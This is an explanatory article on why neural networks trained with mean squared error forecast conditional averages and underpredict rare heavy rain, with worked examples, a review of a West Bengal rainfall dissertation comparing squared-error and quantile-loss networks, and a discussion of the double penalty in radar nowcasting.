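# Why models trained on mean squared error predict averages for rare events

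## What squared error rewards when most values are zero

Regression is the task of predicting a quantity, such as tomorrow's rainfall in millimetres, from known quantities, called inputs. A regression model is a formula with adjustable numbers, and a neural network is a very large formula of this kind, with layers of simple units and sometimes millions of adjustable numbers. Training means adjusting those numbers until the predictions for past cases are close to what happened. A loss function defines closeness by assigning a penalty to every pair of prediction and outcome. At each step of training, an algorithm calculates how a small change in each number would affect the average penalty, then shifts all the numbers slightly in the direction that lowers it.

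The usual penalty is squared error, the square of the difference between prediction and outcome. Its average over many cases is the mean squared error (MSE), and the square root of the MSE is the root mean squared error (RMSE), which has the same units as the outcome. Meteorologists often use these measures. Gneiting found in *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* (2009) that, of the 63 papers in the 2008 volume of *Monthly Weather Review* that scored forecasts by an average error, 58 used squared error or its root.

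In records of daily rain at a weather station or daily sales of a slow-moving product, most values are exactly zero and a few are large. Statisticians call such data zero-inflated, meaning that exact zeros are far more common than an ordinary continuous distribution allows. A model trained on such data with mean squared error (MSE) tends to predict small positive amounts on many days and almost never a large one. These low predictions can come from a bug, but a correctly trained model also produces them, as a few lines of algebra show.

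### Why the best prediction is an average

Start with a model that has no inputs and must output the same number $c$ every day. Write $Y$ for the outcome, $\mu$ for its mean and $E$ for an average over all days. Since $Y - c = (Y - \mu) + (\mu - c)$, squaring and averaging gives

$$E[(Y-c)^2] = E[(Y-\mu)^2] + 2(\mu-c)\,E[Y-\mu] + (\mu-c)^2.$$

The middle term is zero because deviations from the mean average out to zero. The first term is the variance of the outcome, which does not depend on $c$. That leaves $(\mu-c)^2$, which is zero when $c=\mu$ and positive otherwise. So the mean is the best constant, and any other constant increases the mean squared error by the square of its distance from the mean.

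Now give the model inputs $X$, and sort the days into groups that share the same inputs. Within a group the model can output only one number, but different groups can have different numbers, so the argument above applies to each group separately. The best prediction for a group is the average outcome over that group. This is the conditional mean, $m(x) = E[Y \mid X = x]$. Averaging over the groups, the MSE of any model $f$ splits into two parts:

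$$E[(Y-f(X))^2] = E[(f(X)-m(X))^2] + E[\mathrm{Var}(Y \mid X)].$$

The part containing $f$ is the squared distance between the model's output and the conditional mean. Better training can shrink it, in principle to zero. The other part is the variance among days with identical inputs, which sets a floor on the error that only better inputs can lower. *Forecast Collapse in Time-Series Foundation Models* (Wan, Ma and colleagues, 2026) points out that the proof fails if information from outside the declared inputs leaks into a forecast, because the cross term then need not vanish and the floor no longer holds.

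*Mixture Density Networks* (Bishop, 1994) gives the standard derivation for neural networks, showing that a network trained on squared error approximates the conditional average of its targets. The derivation assumes a very flexible network, unlimited data and training that reaches the lowest possible loss. Real networks fall short on all three, so their predictions only approximate the average. The result does not require bell-shaped errors, so it also holds for zero-inflated data. Squared error cannot distinguish between two distributions that have the same conditional mean and the same overall variance around it.

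Financial price forecasting is an extreme case. If past prices carry no information about the average future return, the conditional mean of the return is zero at every step. In *Forecast collapse of transformer-based models under squared loss in financial time series*, Andreoletti (2026) argues that the flat forecasts people complain about are therefore the expected optimum and that a better architecture would not fix them. A more flexible model can do worse, because it reproduces noise from its training data as fluctuations around the flat line. On euro–dollar exchange rates, a transformer (a widely used type of neural network) had larger errors than a simple linear model in most of the forecast windows Andreoletti examined.

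### Other losses have other targets

Predicting the median minimizes absolute error, which is the size of the miss without squaring. Raising a prediction slightly reduces the error by that amount on every day when the outcome is above the prediction, and increases it by the same amount on every day when the outcome is below. These effects balance when half the days are on each side, no matter how far away the outcomes are. So if more than half the values are zero, the median is zero, however large the other values are.

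Pinball loss is a lopsided absolute error. For a level $\alpha$ between 0 and 1, a prediction $x$ and an outcome $y$, it is

$$L_\alpha(x,y) = \begin{cases} \alpha\,(y-x) & \text{if } y > x,\\ (1-\alpha)\,(x-y) & \text{if } y \le x. \end{cases}$$

At $\alpha = 0.9$, the loss for a prediction that is 1 mm too low is nine times the loss for one that is 1 mm too high. By the same balancing argument, the best prediction is the $\alpha$-quantile, the value that the outcome stays at or below with probability $\alpha$. At $\alpha = 0.5$, the formula is half the absolute error, so the best prediction is again the median.

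Gneiting's paper is the usual reference for this matching of losses to targets, and it shows how a mismatched loss can favour an uninformed forecast over the true mean. In a simulation of a very volatile asset value, one forecaster reported the true conditional mean each day and another always answered 0.05. Over 100,000 forecasts, the constant 0.05 had a slightly better mean absolute error (0.96 against 0.97) but a clearly worse mean squared error (7.61 against 5.07). The asset value was heavily skewed, so its median lay well below its mean, and absolute error favoured low forecasts.

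A later simulation by Gneiting, Biegert and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic measures afford fair comparisons of AIWP and NWP model output*, compares forecasts that are based on the same information but give different statistics. It generated 10,000 skewed outcomes that depended on a known weather state, then used that state to forecast the conditional mean, median and 90% quantile. The mean had the best RMSE (7.58, against 7.75 for the median and 12.46 for the quantile). The median had the best absolute error, and the 90% quantile had by far the best pinball loss at the 90% level (1.43, against 2.58 for the mean). Each forecast is an increasing function of the others, so all three rank the days in the same order and contain the same information about the weather.

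Changing the loss does not always change what a model is trained to predict. Gneiting restates Savage's 1971 theorem that, under mild smoothness conditions, the losses whose optimum is the mean are exactly those of the form $\phi(y)-\phi(x)-\phi'(x)(y-x)$ for some convex function $\phi$. Squared error is the case $\phi(x)=x^2$. Using another loss of this form can affect where an imperfect model makes its mistakes, but a perfectly trained model still outputs the conditional mean. Squared error is also less widely used than it was. Among fifteen recent general-purpose forecasting models whose developers disclose a forecasting loss, Wan and colleagues counted four that use squared error or something close to it and six that use quantile losses.

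### Rain on one day in ten

Suppose that 20 mm of rain falls on 10% of days and none on the others. A model with no inputs minimizes mean squared error (MSE) by predicting the mean, 2 mm, although the median is 0 mm. This prediction is off by 18 mm on 10% of days and by 2 mm on the rest, for an MSE of 0.1 × 324 + 0.9 × 4 = 36.

The model might also have a signal, such as a drop in air pressure, that flags 20% of days. If the chance of rain is 40% on flagged days and 2.5% on the rest, the overall frequency stays at one day in ten. The conditional means are then 0.4 × 20 = 8 mm on flagged days and 0.025 × 20 = 0.5 mm on the others, and predicting them lowers the MSE to 27.

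| Kind of day | Share of days | Prediction (mm) | Rain (mm) | Squared error | Contribution to MSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged, wet | 8% | 8 | 20 | 144 | 11.5 |
| Flagged, dry | 12% | 8 | 0 | 64 | 7.7 |
| Unflagged, wet | 2% | 0.5 | 20 | 380.25 | 7.6 |
| Unflagged, dry | 78% | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.2 |

No model with these inputs could have a lower mean squared error, because all 27 units of this model's error are variance that the flag leaves unexplained. Yet its highest prediction is 8 mm, so a flood office's alarm set at 10 mm would never sound, even though it rains 20 mm about 36 times a year.

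The 8 mm is also an amount of rain that never falls in this climate. Bishop made the general point that the average of several correct answers need not be a correct answer. *Why Deterministic AI Weather Models Fail at Extremes and Physical Conservation* (2026) illustrates this with a simulated toy system that jumps at random between −1, 0 and 1. From two of the three states, a network trained on squared error predicted about 0.75 and 0.50, values the system cannot take.

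The predictions also vary less than the rain does, which forecasters call under-dispersion. Their standard deviation is 3 mm, against 6 mm for the rain. Wan and colleagues prove that when a forecast has its best possible scaling, the ratio of its spread to the outcome's spread equals the correlation between the two, which is 0.5 here. A forecast based on weak information must therefore vary much less than the outcome to minimise squared error. If we double every prediction's distance from the overall mean of 2 mm, the spread matches that of real rain, but the predictions become 14 mm and −1 mm and the MSE rises back to 36, the same as for the model with no inputs.

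In the example, the MSE is 96 on flagged days and 9.75 on the others, although the model is perfect on both. A difference in MSE between places or seasons can therefore come from noise rather than model error. Wan and colleagues show that when noise levels differ between series much more than model errors do, ranking the series by MSE comes close to ranking them by noise.

### Large penalties, low predictions

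Squared error penalizes a 20 mm miss 400 times as much as a 1 mm miss. In the example, wet days are a tenth of all days but account for about 71% of the MSE. One might expect a loss that puts so much weight on heavy rain to push predictions up towards it, so it seems contradictory that models trained on this loss predict averages.

Squared error does push predictions up on flagged days, from the median of 0 mm to the conditional mean of 8 mm. They rise no further because the inputs are the same on wet and dry flagged days, so the model has to make the same prediction for both. Raising that prediction from 8 to 12 mm would reduce the squared error by 80 on wet days (from 144 to 64) and increase it by 80 on dry days (from 64 to 144). Since 60% of flagged days are dry and 40% are wet, the average squared error on flagged days would rise by 48 − 32 = 16, which is the square of the 4 mm step away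 from the conditional mean, as the proof requires. Predicting 20 mm would eliminate the error on wet flagged days but raise the overall MSE from 27 to about 56.

So the 71% tells us where the error sits, and that is a poor guide to how much of it a model could remove. Nearly everything turns on how well the inputs separate wet days from dry ones. In this climate the best prediction is always 20 mm multiplied by the chance of rain, and it passes 10 mm only where that chance is above one half. A better signal would get it there. A longer training run on the same signal would not. (When the doubt is about where a storm will be, and not whether it will rain, forecasters know a close relative of this arithmetic as the double penalty.)

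One can change this balance by counting wet days more heavily in the loss. Gneiting shows that if the squared error carries a weight $w(y)$ that depends on the outcome, the best prediction moves from $E[Y]$ to $E[Y\,w(Y)]/E[w(Y)]$, with all averages taken over days that share the same inputs. If wet days count four times as much as dry days, the best predictions in the example become about 14.5 mm on flagged days and 1.9 mm on the others. The flood office's alarm now sounds on every flagged day, but the model predicts an average of 4.4 mm a day when the actual average is 2 mm. Whether that is an improvement depends on what the forecast is for, and it would be a poor forecast for someone filling a reservoir.

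With the same flag, the best prediction under absolute error is 0 mm every day, because even a flagged day is more likely to be dry than wet. Under pinball loss at the 90% level, the best prediction is 20 mm on flagged days and 0 mm on the rest.

### Averaging and constant output

The discussion so far assumes a model that uses its inputs properly. A network can instead fail by outputting the same number whatever the inputs are, which can look similar. In the example, such a network would predict 2 mm every day. Its MSE would be 36, of which 27 is unavoidable and 9 is avoidable error from ignoring the flag. A constant output is a failure only if the inputs hold information about the average; otherwise, it is the right answer.

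A network can end up predicting the same value for every input for several reasons. One involves rectified linear units (ReLUs), which many networks use and which output zero whenever the weighted sum of their inputs is negative. If every unit in one layer outputs zero for every training case, no information about the inputs gets past that layer, and no correction signal gets back through it. Training can then adjust only a constant added near the output, and it moves that constant to the best single value. Lu, Karniadakis and Su (2018), in *Collapse of Deep and Narrow Neural Nets*, saw this in about 90% of runs when they trained a network with ten layers of two units to reproduce the function $|x|$, which a two-layer network of the same width can represent exactly. The constant was the mean under squared error and the median under absolute error. Two units per layer is very narrow, and by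 their formula a network of this shape has about a 92% chance of starting out with a zero output for a given input. With 64 units per layer, the chance is practically zero.

Wider networks can still lose units during training. Arnekvist, Carvalho and colleagues (2020), in *The effect of Target Normalization and Momentum on Dying ReLU*, found that this happens more often when the target values vary little and training uses momentum, a common technique that carries part of each adjustment over into the next. The rain in the example has a standard deviation of 6 in millimetres but 0.006 in metres, so using metres without rescaling would make a network more likely to lose units.

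A healthy network also goes through a phase of predicting nearly the same value for every input. In *Early learning of the optimal constant solution in neural networks and humans*, Rubruck, Bauer and colleagues (2024) proved for a simplified class of networks, and observed in image classifiers, that networks first learn to output the average target and only later learn to use the inputs. If training stalls or stops too early, the network still predicts the average. A network that works well on familiar inputs may also fall back to roughly that constant on inputs far from its training data. According to *Exactness at Inference* (2026), this applies to networks with many inputs or with internal normalisation, whereas small regression networks without normalisation tend to produce wild values. The paper describes the fallback as more dangerous in some respects, because people are less likely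 to question a plausible middling number.

Flat forecasts can have more than one cause. Wan and colleagues trained one network design with squared error on hourly data for 1,000 US stocks, once to predict returns and once to predict changes in trading volume. The spread of the return forecasts was only 0.027 of the real spread, so they were nearly flat. For volume, the ratio was 0.391. A broken design would be unlikely to improve this much on the same stocks just because the target was more predictable, so most of the flatness seems to come from averaging over outcomes the network couldn't predict. But some of it had another cause. When they trained the same design to maximise correlation with the returns across stocks, the correlation rose from 0.046 to 0.124, so the version trained on squared error had not used all the useful information in its inputs.

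In the flagged-days example, a working network trained on squared error predicts either 8 mm or 0.5 mm depending on the flag, while a network with a dead layer always predicts 2 mm. With absolute error, even a network that has learned the flag perfectly predicts 0 mm every day, as does one with a dead layer, because the median is zero with or without the flag. The two networks therefore get identical scores, and telling them apart requires looking at what the network computes before its final output or retraining the final step with a different loss.

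## Daily rainfall in West Bengal: one network, two kinds of output

Retraining a network with a different loss can show whether a low forecast hides useful information. Ghosh did something close to this in *Daily Rainfall Forecasting over West Bengal with Spatio-Temporal Graph Networks*, a master's dissertation submitted to the Indian Statistical Institute in June 2026. Ghosh trained one network design twice to forecast the next day's rain, first with squared error and one output per station, then with pinball loss and eleven.

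Each forecast uses the past seven days of weather at 291 rain gauge sites in the Indian state of West Bengal to predict the next day's rain at all of them. Because 69% of the possible daily gauge readings since 1901 are missing, Ghosh took both the input weather and the rain to be predicted from ERA5-Land. This is a reanalysis, a gridded reconstruction of past weather that combines a physical model with observations. It supplies rain, temperature, dew point, pressure and two wind components for every day from 1970 to 2023. The test period runs from December 2015 to December 2023 and contains nearly 860,000 station-days, each a single day at a single station.

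The network links every station to all others within 100 km, about 62 on average. For each of the seven days, a graph-attention layer combines a station's data with its neighbours', using weights that the network learns. A recurrent layer then processes the seven combinations in order, updating a running summary. These layers form the encoder, which turns inputs into internal features, and the output layer turns those features into a prediction. Trained with squared error, the network had an RMSE of 8.78 mm, compared with 8.99 mm for a similar network without learned neighbour weights.

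### Predictions that match the average

Ghosh sorted the test station-days by predicted amount, cut them into twelve groups of equal size and compared the average prediction in each group with the average rain. The two agreed almost exactly. Forecasters call this kind of agreement calibration. The predictions varied much less than the rain, with a standard deviation of 8.5 mm against 12.0 mm. None exceeded about 107 mm, while the wettest station-day had 336 mm, so roughly two-thirds of the observed range lay above anything the network predicted. (The dissertation puts the unreachable part at a third, which is really the part that the predictions cover.)

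These figures fit the theory well. The ratio of the two spreads is 0.71. By the rule from Wan and colleagues, a well-scaled forecast with that ratio also has a correlation of 0.71 with the rain, which would give an RMSE of about 8.5 mm. The actual RMSE of 8.78 mm implies that each extra millimetre of predicted rain came with about 0.96 mm of extra observed rain. So these narrow forecasts were, if anything, slightly too wide to minimise squared error.

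The group averages are not enough to support Ghosh's conclusion that the network estimates the conditional mean almost optimally. A network with a dead layer that predicted the overall mean every day would pass the same check. The spread of 8.5 mm rules out a dead network, but another network might still separate wet days from dry ones better using the same inputs.

For yes/no events, the dissertation uses the critical success index (CSI), the number of hits divided by the sum of hits, misses and false alarms. The CSI was about 0.70 for telling wet days from dry ones. Forecasting rain every day would already score about 0.5 if the same definition of a wet day applies, because the reanalysis has rain on about half of all days. For heavy rain, at least 64.5 mm in a day, the CSI was 0.142. At 124.5 mm it was zero because no prediction was that high.

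The dissertation is inconsistent about the highest prediction. The diagnosis gives 107 mm, the conclusion gives "near 70 mm", and a plot for the network without learned neighbour weights reaches about 130 mm. The 70 mm figure also appears in an experiment on gauge data and probably came from there. It can hardly be right for the main network, because the hit rate can't be lower than the CSI. The network must therefore have predicted 64.5 mm or more on at least 14% of heavy-rain days, and those predictions are very unlikely to have all fallen between 64.5 and 70 mm.

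The wettest 2.4% of station-days, those above 35.6 mm, accounted for 59% of the squared error, and the wettest 0.1% accounted for a fifth. That corresponds to an RMSE of about 43 mm on the wettest 2.4% and under 6 mm on the rest. Ghosh infers that a meaningful improvement has to come from the heavy days. But the 59%, like the 71% in the flagged-days example, doesn't measure how much of that error a model could remove.

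### Changes that barely moved the error

Before building the graph network, Ghosh tried other losses on a simpler recurrent network, which used gauge data and processed each station separately. Its RMSE was 15.82 mm. A loss that discounted small errors gave 15.81 mm, and tripling that loss from June to September gave 15.84 mm. Neither result is surprising. The discount fades as errors grow, so the largest errors were penalized as before, whether too high or too low. The time of year was already an input, so the seasonal weight multiplied the loss by the same number for every outcome that could follow a given input, which doesn't change the best prediction. Training on the logarithm of rainfall moved the target in the wrong direction, because the average of logarithms, converted back to millimetres, is lower than the average rainfall. Those forecasts were 3.63 mm too low on average.

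Ghosh then kept squared error and made six attempts to improve the graph network's encoder or its training. Several used masked reconstruction, in which the programmer hides about 15% of the weather readings and the network learns to fill them in. This task needs no rainfall forecasts.

| Version | RMSE (mm) | CSI at 64.5 mm |
|---|---|---|
| Original network | 8.78 | 0.142 |
| Latitude, longitude and elevation as extra inputs | 8.78 | 0.143 |
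| Second graph-attention layer | 8.88 | 0.107 |
| Masked reconstruction first, then rainfall | 8.70 | 0.167 |
| Masked reconstruction and rainfall together | 8.81 | 0.103 |
| Predicting the other weather variables as a side task | 8.76 | 0.107 |
| Reconstruction, then side task, then rainfall alone | 8.76 | 0.156 |

The RMSE stayed within about 1% of the original, and Ghosh concludes that the encoder is near its limit and that the single-number output is the bottleneck. The experiment was meant to settle the question either way, but RMSE improves only when the model predicts the average better. If an encoder learned to distinguish days of steady 20 mm rain from days with the same average but a small chance of 200 mm, its RMSE would not improve, although a flood office would find the distinction very useful.

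The result also applies only to these inputs. When Ghosh trained the same design on stations in the Himalaya, adding location and elevation lowered the RMSE from 7.99 to 7.71 mm, a larger gain than any in the table. *RainCheck* (Alve, Mahmud and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result from neighbouring Bangladesh, where new information improved next-day rain forecasts from 35 gauges more than a new architecture did. A method based on decision trees had 10.4% less squared error than a seasonal average for each station, and a recurrent network had 9.5% less. Giving the tree method the latest rain at the other stations increased its reduction to 14.0%.

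### Eleven quantiles instead of one number

The second model has the same inputs, station links, encoder design and training budget as the first. Its output layer gives eleven quantiles of rainfall in millimetres for each station and day, from the 5% level to 99.9%, with six of them at 90% or above. To keep the quantiles in order, the layer predicts the lowest one and then the non-negative step from each quantile to the next. Training minimises the pinball loss averaged over the eleven levels, which trains each output to estimate its own quantile.

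Together the quantiles describe a whole distribution. If the 90% quantile for tomorrow is 64.5 mm, the forecast chance of more rain than that is 10%. Ghosh trained one version from scratch and another that was first trained on masked reconstruction. When the version trained from scratch forecast a given chance of heavy rain, heavy rain followed about that often, though slightly less often when the forecast chance was high.

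A second check is the percentile of the forecast distribution at which the actual rainfall fell. For a calibrated forecast, these percentiles are evenly spread and average 50. They averaged 51 for the version trained from scratch and 40 for the pretrained one, so the pretrained version's distributions were too high. The average of 51 is only weak evidence of calibration, since distributions that are too narrow at both ends can also produce it.

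For yes/no events, the Brier score measures the squared error of the forecast probability. If $p_i$ is the forecast chance of the event on station-day $i$, and $o_i$ is 1 if it happened and 0 if it did not, the score over $N$ station-days is

$$\mathrm{BS} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i-o_i)^2.$$

The Brier skill score, $1-\mathrm{BS}/\mathrm{BS}_{\mathrm{ref}}$, is the fraction by which a model lowers a reference forecast's Brier score. Ghosh used a reference that always predicts the event's overall frequency. Rain of at least 35.6 mm fell on 2.43% of station-days, so the reference scored 0.0243 × 0.9757 = 0.0237. The quantile network scored 0.0183, for a skill of 23%. Its skill was 15% at 64.5 mm and 8% at 124.5 mm. Pretraining raised the skill at the three thresholds to 24%, 18% and 9%.

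A constant frequency is an easy reference to beat in a monsoon climate. *Measuring forecast skill* (Hamill and Juras, 2006) illustrates the problem with two imaginary islands where the weather can't be forecast. Forecasters who know only each island's usual climate still earn positive skill if the reference pools the islands. In West Bengal, suppose that every day above 35.6 mm fell in the four monsoon months. A forecaster who gave a chance of 7.3% throughout those months and zero otherwise would have a skill of about 5% without looking at the weather. Differences between stations would add to that, while the seasonal contribution shrinks for rarer events. So some of the 23% comes from knowing the season and the station, though probably not most of it.

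Ghosh's Brier results compare the quantile network only with a constant frequency. The comparison with the squared-error network matters most here, but Ghosh reports no Brier score for that network, whose forecasts would first need to be converted into probabilities.

The dissertation also compares the two networks by RMSE. Using the median of each distribution as a single-number forecast gives an RMSE of about 9.0 mm, slightly worse than the other network's 8.78 mm. Ghosh explains that the error is higher because the forecast uses the median instead of the mean. An average calculated from the eleven quantiles would probably give a lower RMSE, but the dissertation does not report one.

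The median has a lower mean absolute error than the mean, about 3.5 mm against 3.9 mm. The full distribution has a continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) of 2.50 mm. This score compares a whole forecast distribution with what happened, and for a single-number forecast it equals the absolute error. Replacing the mean with the median therefore accounts for about 0.4 mm of the improvement from 3.9 to 2.5 mm, and forecasting the full distribution accounts for the remaining 1.0 mm.

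### Choosing when to warn

A forecaster can turn the quantiles into warnings by picking a level and warning whenever the quantile at that level reaches 64.5 mm. With the 90% quantile, this means warning whenever the chance of heavy rain is at least 10%. A higher level catches more days of heavy rain but also raises more false alarms. The counts below follow from the hit rates and warning frequencies Ghosh gives for the pretrained version.

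| Quantile used for the warning | Heavy days caught, per 100 | False alarms per 100 heavy days | CSI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (median) | 7 | fewer than 100 | at most 0.07 |
| 90% | 55 | about 190 | 0.187 |
| 99% | 85 | about 1,000 | about 0.08 |

At the 90% level, the quantile network trained from scratch had a CSI of 0.170, against 0.142 for the squared-error network. At the median, the quantile network did much worse than the squared-error network. Changing the loss therefore doesn't improve warnings unless someone also chooses a suitable quantile level.

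CSI was highest at a level of about 80%, where it reached 0.21 for the network trained from scratch and 0.22 with pretraining. Ghosh found this peak on the test data and rightly calls it optimistic. *Deep Learning for Day Forecasts from Sparse Observations* (2023) avoids the problem by using separate validation data to choose the warning probability for MetNet-3, a neural network that forecasts up to a day ahead.

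The position of the peak agrees with a 1989 result by Mason. As *A User-Focused Approach to Evaluating Probabilistic and Categorical Forecasts* (2023) restates it, a forecaster maximises the expected CSI by warning whenever the chance of the event is at least CSI/(1 + CSI). For a CSI of 0.21, this threshold is 17%, which corresponds to the 83% quantile. *A scoring framework for tiered warnings and multicategorical forecasts* (2021) points out that under this rule less skilful forecasters should warn at lower probabilities than skilful ones, although a resident deciding whether to move the car has the same costs whoever makes the forecast. A flood office would do better to set the warning threshold from the costs of missed floods and false alarms.

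### What the second network reveals about the first

The quantile network's results show that these inputs and this architecture can support calibrated warnings of heavy rain. They don't establish whether the squared-error network had already learned the information required for such warnings, because neither quantile encoder started from that network's encoder. Ghosh trained one from scratch and pretrained the other with masked reconstruction.

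A more basic problem with the CSI comparison is that the quantile network could warn when the chance of heavy rain was only 10%, while the squared-error network had to predict an average of 64.5 mm to count as warning. A fairer comparison, which the dissertation does not report, would lower the squared-error network's threshold to, say, 40 mm, with the exact figure chosen on validation data.

Mason's rule suggests that a lower warning threshold would raise the network's CSI. At a CSI of 0.142, extra warnings raise the score if more than about 12% of them are correct. If the network's calibration holds for heavy rain, the days on which it predicted just under 64.5 mm averaged nearly that much, and it would be strange if fewer than one in eight of them reached 64.5 mm. The existing forecasts could therefore very likely score above 0.142 with a lower threshold, but whether they could exceed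 0.170 is unknown.

Such adjustments can reverse a comparison between models. In *A Free Knob*, Munim, Saiem and colleagues (2026) stretched the rain amounts in finished forecasts to match the distribution of observed rain, without retraining the models or changing which places or days ranked as wetter. Before the adjustment, three days ahead, the AI weather model FuXi predicted only 16% as many cases of 50 mm in a day as occurred, and its CSI was 0.025 lower than that of a leading physics-based model. After the same adjustment to both, FuXi's CSI was 0.082 higher.

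Chance could also account for a gap of 0.028. Ghosh trained each version once, with one random seed, and acknowledges that the variation between runs is unknown. The squared-error versions in the earlier table ranged from 0.103 to 0.167 in CSI while their RMSE hardly changed, and the best of them nearly matched the quantile network's 0.170. In another of their experiments, Munim and colleagues trained five networks to count people in photographs of crowds, changing only the seed. The CSI for dense patches ranged from 0.002 to 0.319, although the count errors differed by a factor of only 1.7. The score has the same weakness for rainfall as for crowds, since a small shift in the predicted amounts moves many cases across a fixed threshold.

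There is also evidence that quantile training can change what an encoder learns. *Beyond MSE* (van Nieuwkoop and Mehrkanoon, 2026) trained one network design on Dutch radar images with several losses. The quantile version's median forecast had an MSE 8.6% lower than the forecast of the version trained on MSE. With ideal training and the same inputs, a median cannot beat a mean on squared error, so the quantile version must have fitted the data better. *Beyond MSE* suggests that learning the upper quantiles improved the features that all the outputs share. If something similar happened in West Bengal, the second network may have used some features that the first never learned.

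Training on squared error may even make a network less likely to keep such information. *The Prevalence of Neural Collapse in Neural Multivariate Regression* (2024) reports that when training penalises large weights, the features in the last layer before the output tend to collapse to as many dimensions as there are targets. With one target, only one dimension remains, and it encodes the predicted average. *Deep Neural Regression Collapse* (2026) describes collapsed features in other layers as well. Ghosh measured about 3.1 effective dimensions in the station features, compared with 5.9 after masked reconstruction. The original encoder had therefore kept more than one dimension, but nobody has tested whether the others contain information about heavy rain.

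A direct test would be to freeze the squared-error encoder and train only a new output layer with pinball loss. If the resulting warnings were as good as those of the fully retrained network, the encoder must already have contained the information needed for them. A simpler test requires no retraining and uses only the network's existing forecasts. *Easy Uncertainty Quantification (EasyUQ)* (2022) describes a method that uses past forecasts and outcomes to convert each single-number forecast into a calibrated distribution, assuming that higher forecasts mean more rain. The Brier scores of these distributions could be compared directly with the quantile network's. Poor scores would be harder to interpret than in the first test, because an encoder can contain information that is lost in its single output.

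### Smoothed rain and real gauges

All these results concern reanalysis rain, which is easier to predict than rain measured by gauges. Ghosh compared the two at sixteen stations with nearly complete records. Both averaged about 6.4 mm a day, but the standard deviation was 19.5 mm for the gauges and 13.7 mm for the reanalysis. The gauges were dry on 71% of days, compared with 52% in the reanalysis. The same graph-attention design had an RMSE of 17.60 mm when trained and tested on gauge rain and 10.42 mm on reanalysis rain. Given the standard deviations, it explained roughly 19% of the variance in gauge rain and 42% in reanalysis rain. Its gauge forecasts never exceeded about 70 mm, although the rain reached 350 mm, and their RMSE was only 5% lower than that of predicting the average for the time of year.

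A 10% chance of heavy rain that is calibrated to the reanalysis is therefore not calibrated to rain at a gauge. Over all stations with enough data, the median correlation between the reanalysis and gauge records was 0.37, and only 0.24 on rainy days. The quantile method might also work on gauge data, but Ghosh did not train it on that data.

The Bangladeshi results suggest how much harder that would be. Using real gauges and a threshold of 44 mm, Alve and colleagues found that a squared-error forecast reached the threshold on only 11% of the days when the rainfall did. A separate model, trained to predict the probability of such rain, identified 37% of those days when they issued warnings at a probability of 18% or more, a cutoff they chose using the test data. About 27% of its warnings were correct, which makes the CSI about 0.18. Its Brier skill was only 5.3%, measured against a reference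 that varied by station and season. They also kept the warning threshold for the squared-error forecast at the full 44 mm, so their comparison has the same gap as the one in West Bengal.

Jain, Batra and colleagues described the same smoothing in forecasts for the whole of India, based on gridded gauge data, in *Deep learning for short-range monsoon rainfall forecast using ground truth rainfall data*, a paper at a NeurIPS 2025 workshop on climate change. Their evidence for it is thin, consisting of plots for Mumbai and Ahmedabad that compare squared error with a replacement loss. The replacement loss is the size of the error raised to the power 1.5 when the forecast is too low, and just the size of the error when the forecast is too high. In the earlier example of flagged days with a 40% chance of 20 mm, the best prediction under this loss is 19 mm, instead of the mean of 8 mm. But measuring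 the same rain in centimetres lowers the best prediction to 10 mm, because changing units scales the two penalties by different factors.

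## Radar forecasts of rain in the next few hours

Meteorologists call forecasts for the next hour or two nowcasts. Radar already shows most of the rain, and much of the uncertainty is about where it will go, whereas the uncertainty in a next-day forecast is mainly about whether it will rain. A weather radar sends out pulses and measures how strongly raindrops reflect them, and a formula converts the reflected signal $Z$ into a rain rate $R$ in millimetres per hour. *Deep learning for precipitation nowcasting* (An, Oh and colleagues, 2024) gives a common version, $Z = 200R^{1.6}$. National weather services combine their radars into one map, often with 1 km cells and a new image every five minutes.

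Traditional methods estimate how the rain moved between recent images and assume it will keep moving the same way. An and colleagues point out that this limits their ability to forecast rain that forms or dies out along the way. *Quantifying the Location Error of Precipitation Nowcasts* (Costa Tomaz de Souza, Ayzel and Heistermann, 2020) divides the total error into an error of location and an error in how the intensity changes. In *Spatial and temporal evaluation of radar rainfall nowcasting techniques on 1,533 events* (2020), Imhoff, Brauer and colleagues suspected that growth and decay caused most of the errors in their Dutch tests. A neural network can learn movement, growth and decay together from past radar sequences. It takes the last few maps as input and outputs a map for each future time. The simplest loss is the squared error in each cell, averaged over the map.

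### A storm in one of ten cells

Suppose a storm is certain to drop 20 mm of rain on exactly one of ten cells, but the radar doesn't show which one. A forecast that puts the storm in the wrong cell has a squared error of 20² = 400 in the cell where it rained and another 400 in the cell where rain was forecast, for a total of 800. This is called the double penalty, and it is the same whether the forecast is off by one cell or nine. Forecasting no rain at all gives a total of only 400, so a forecaster scores better by leaving the storm out than by placing it slightly wrong. *A dataset of one-dimensional idealized probabilistic fields* (2026) also describes this undesirable consequence.

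Forecasting 2 mm in every cell gives a total squared error of 18² + 9 × 2² = 360. No other forecast has a lower expected squared error, because 2 mm is the conditional mean in each cell. The total of 20 mm is right, but the map shows light rain everywhere and no storm. According to *Can we integrate spatial verification methods into neural-network loss functions* (2022), the double penalty encourages networks not to predict spatially rare events at all. Minimizing squared error still produces light rain in this example, but minimizing absolute error produces a forecast of no rain, which has a total absolute error of 20, compared with 36 for 2 mm everywhere.

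Uncertainty about the rain's position usually grows with lead time, the interval between the last radar image and the time being forecast. The table repeats the calculation for different numbers of equally likely cells.

| Cells the storm could hit | Best forecast in each (mm) | Expected squared error of that forecast | Storm in one random cell | No rain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 0 | 0 | 400 |
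| 2 | 10 | 200 | 400 | 400 |
| 4 | 5 | 300 | 600 | 400 |
| 10 | 2 | 360 | 720 | 400 |
| 40 | 0.5 | 390 | 780 | 400 |

A random guess has exactly twice the mean squared error of the best forecast in every row. The same is true whenever a forecaster draws a map at random from the true distribution of possible outcomes. The map and the outcome vary independently around the conditional mean by the same amount, so their variances add.

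Real networks similarly lose detail as they forecast further ahead. Ravuri, Lenc and colleagues (2021), in *Skillful Precipitation Nowcasting using Deep Generative Models of Radar*, tested a U-Net, a common type of image network, on British radar with 1 km cells. Its 30-minute forecasts had no more fine detail than radar images coarsened to 8 km, and its 90-minute forecasts had no more than images coarsened to 32 km. They had trained it on absolute error with extra weight on heavy rain, so losses other than squared error can also produce blur.

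*GOES-East full-disk AI nowcasting of cloud evolution in observation space* (2026) compares versions of a satellite-image forecasting model that used time steps of 10, 20 or 30 minutes. Longer steps gave blurrier forecasts. The 30-minute version lost many of the very cold cloud tops that mark strong storms, presumably because clouds can change more in 30 minutes than in 10.

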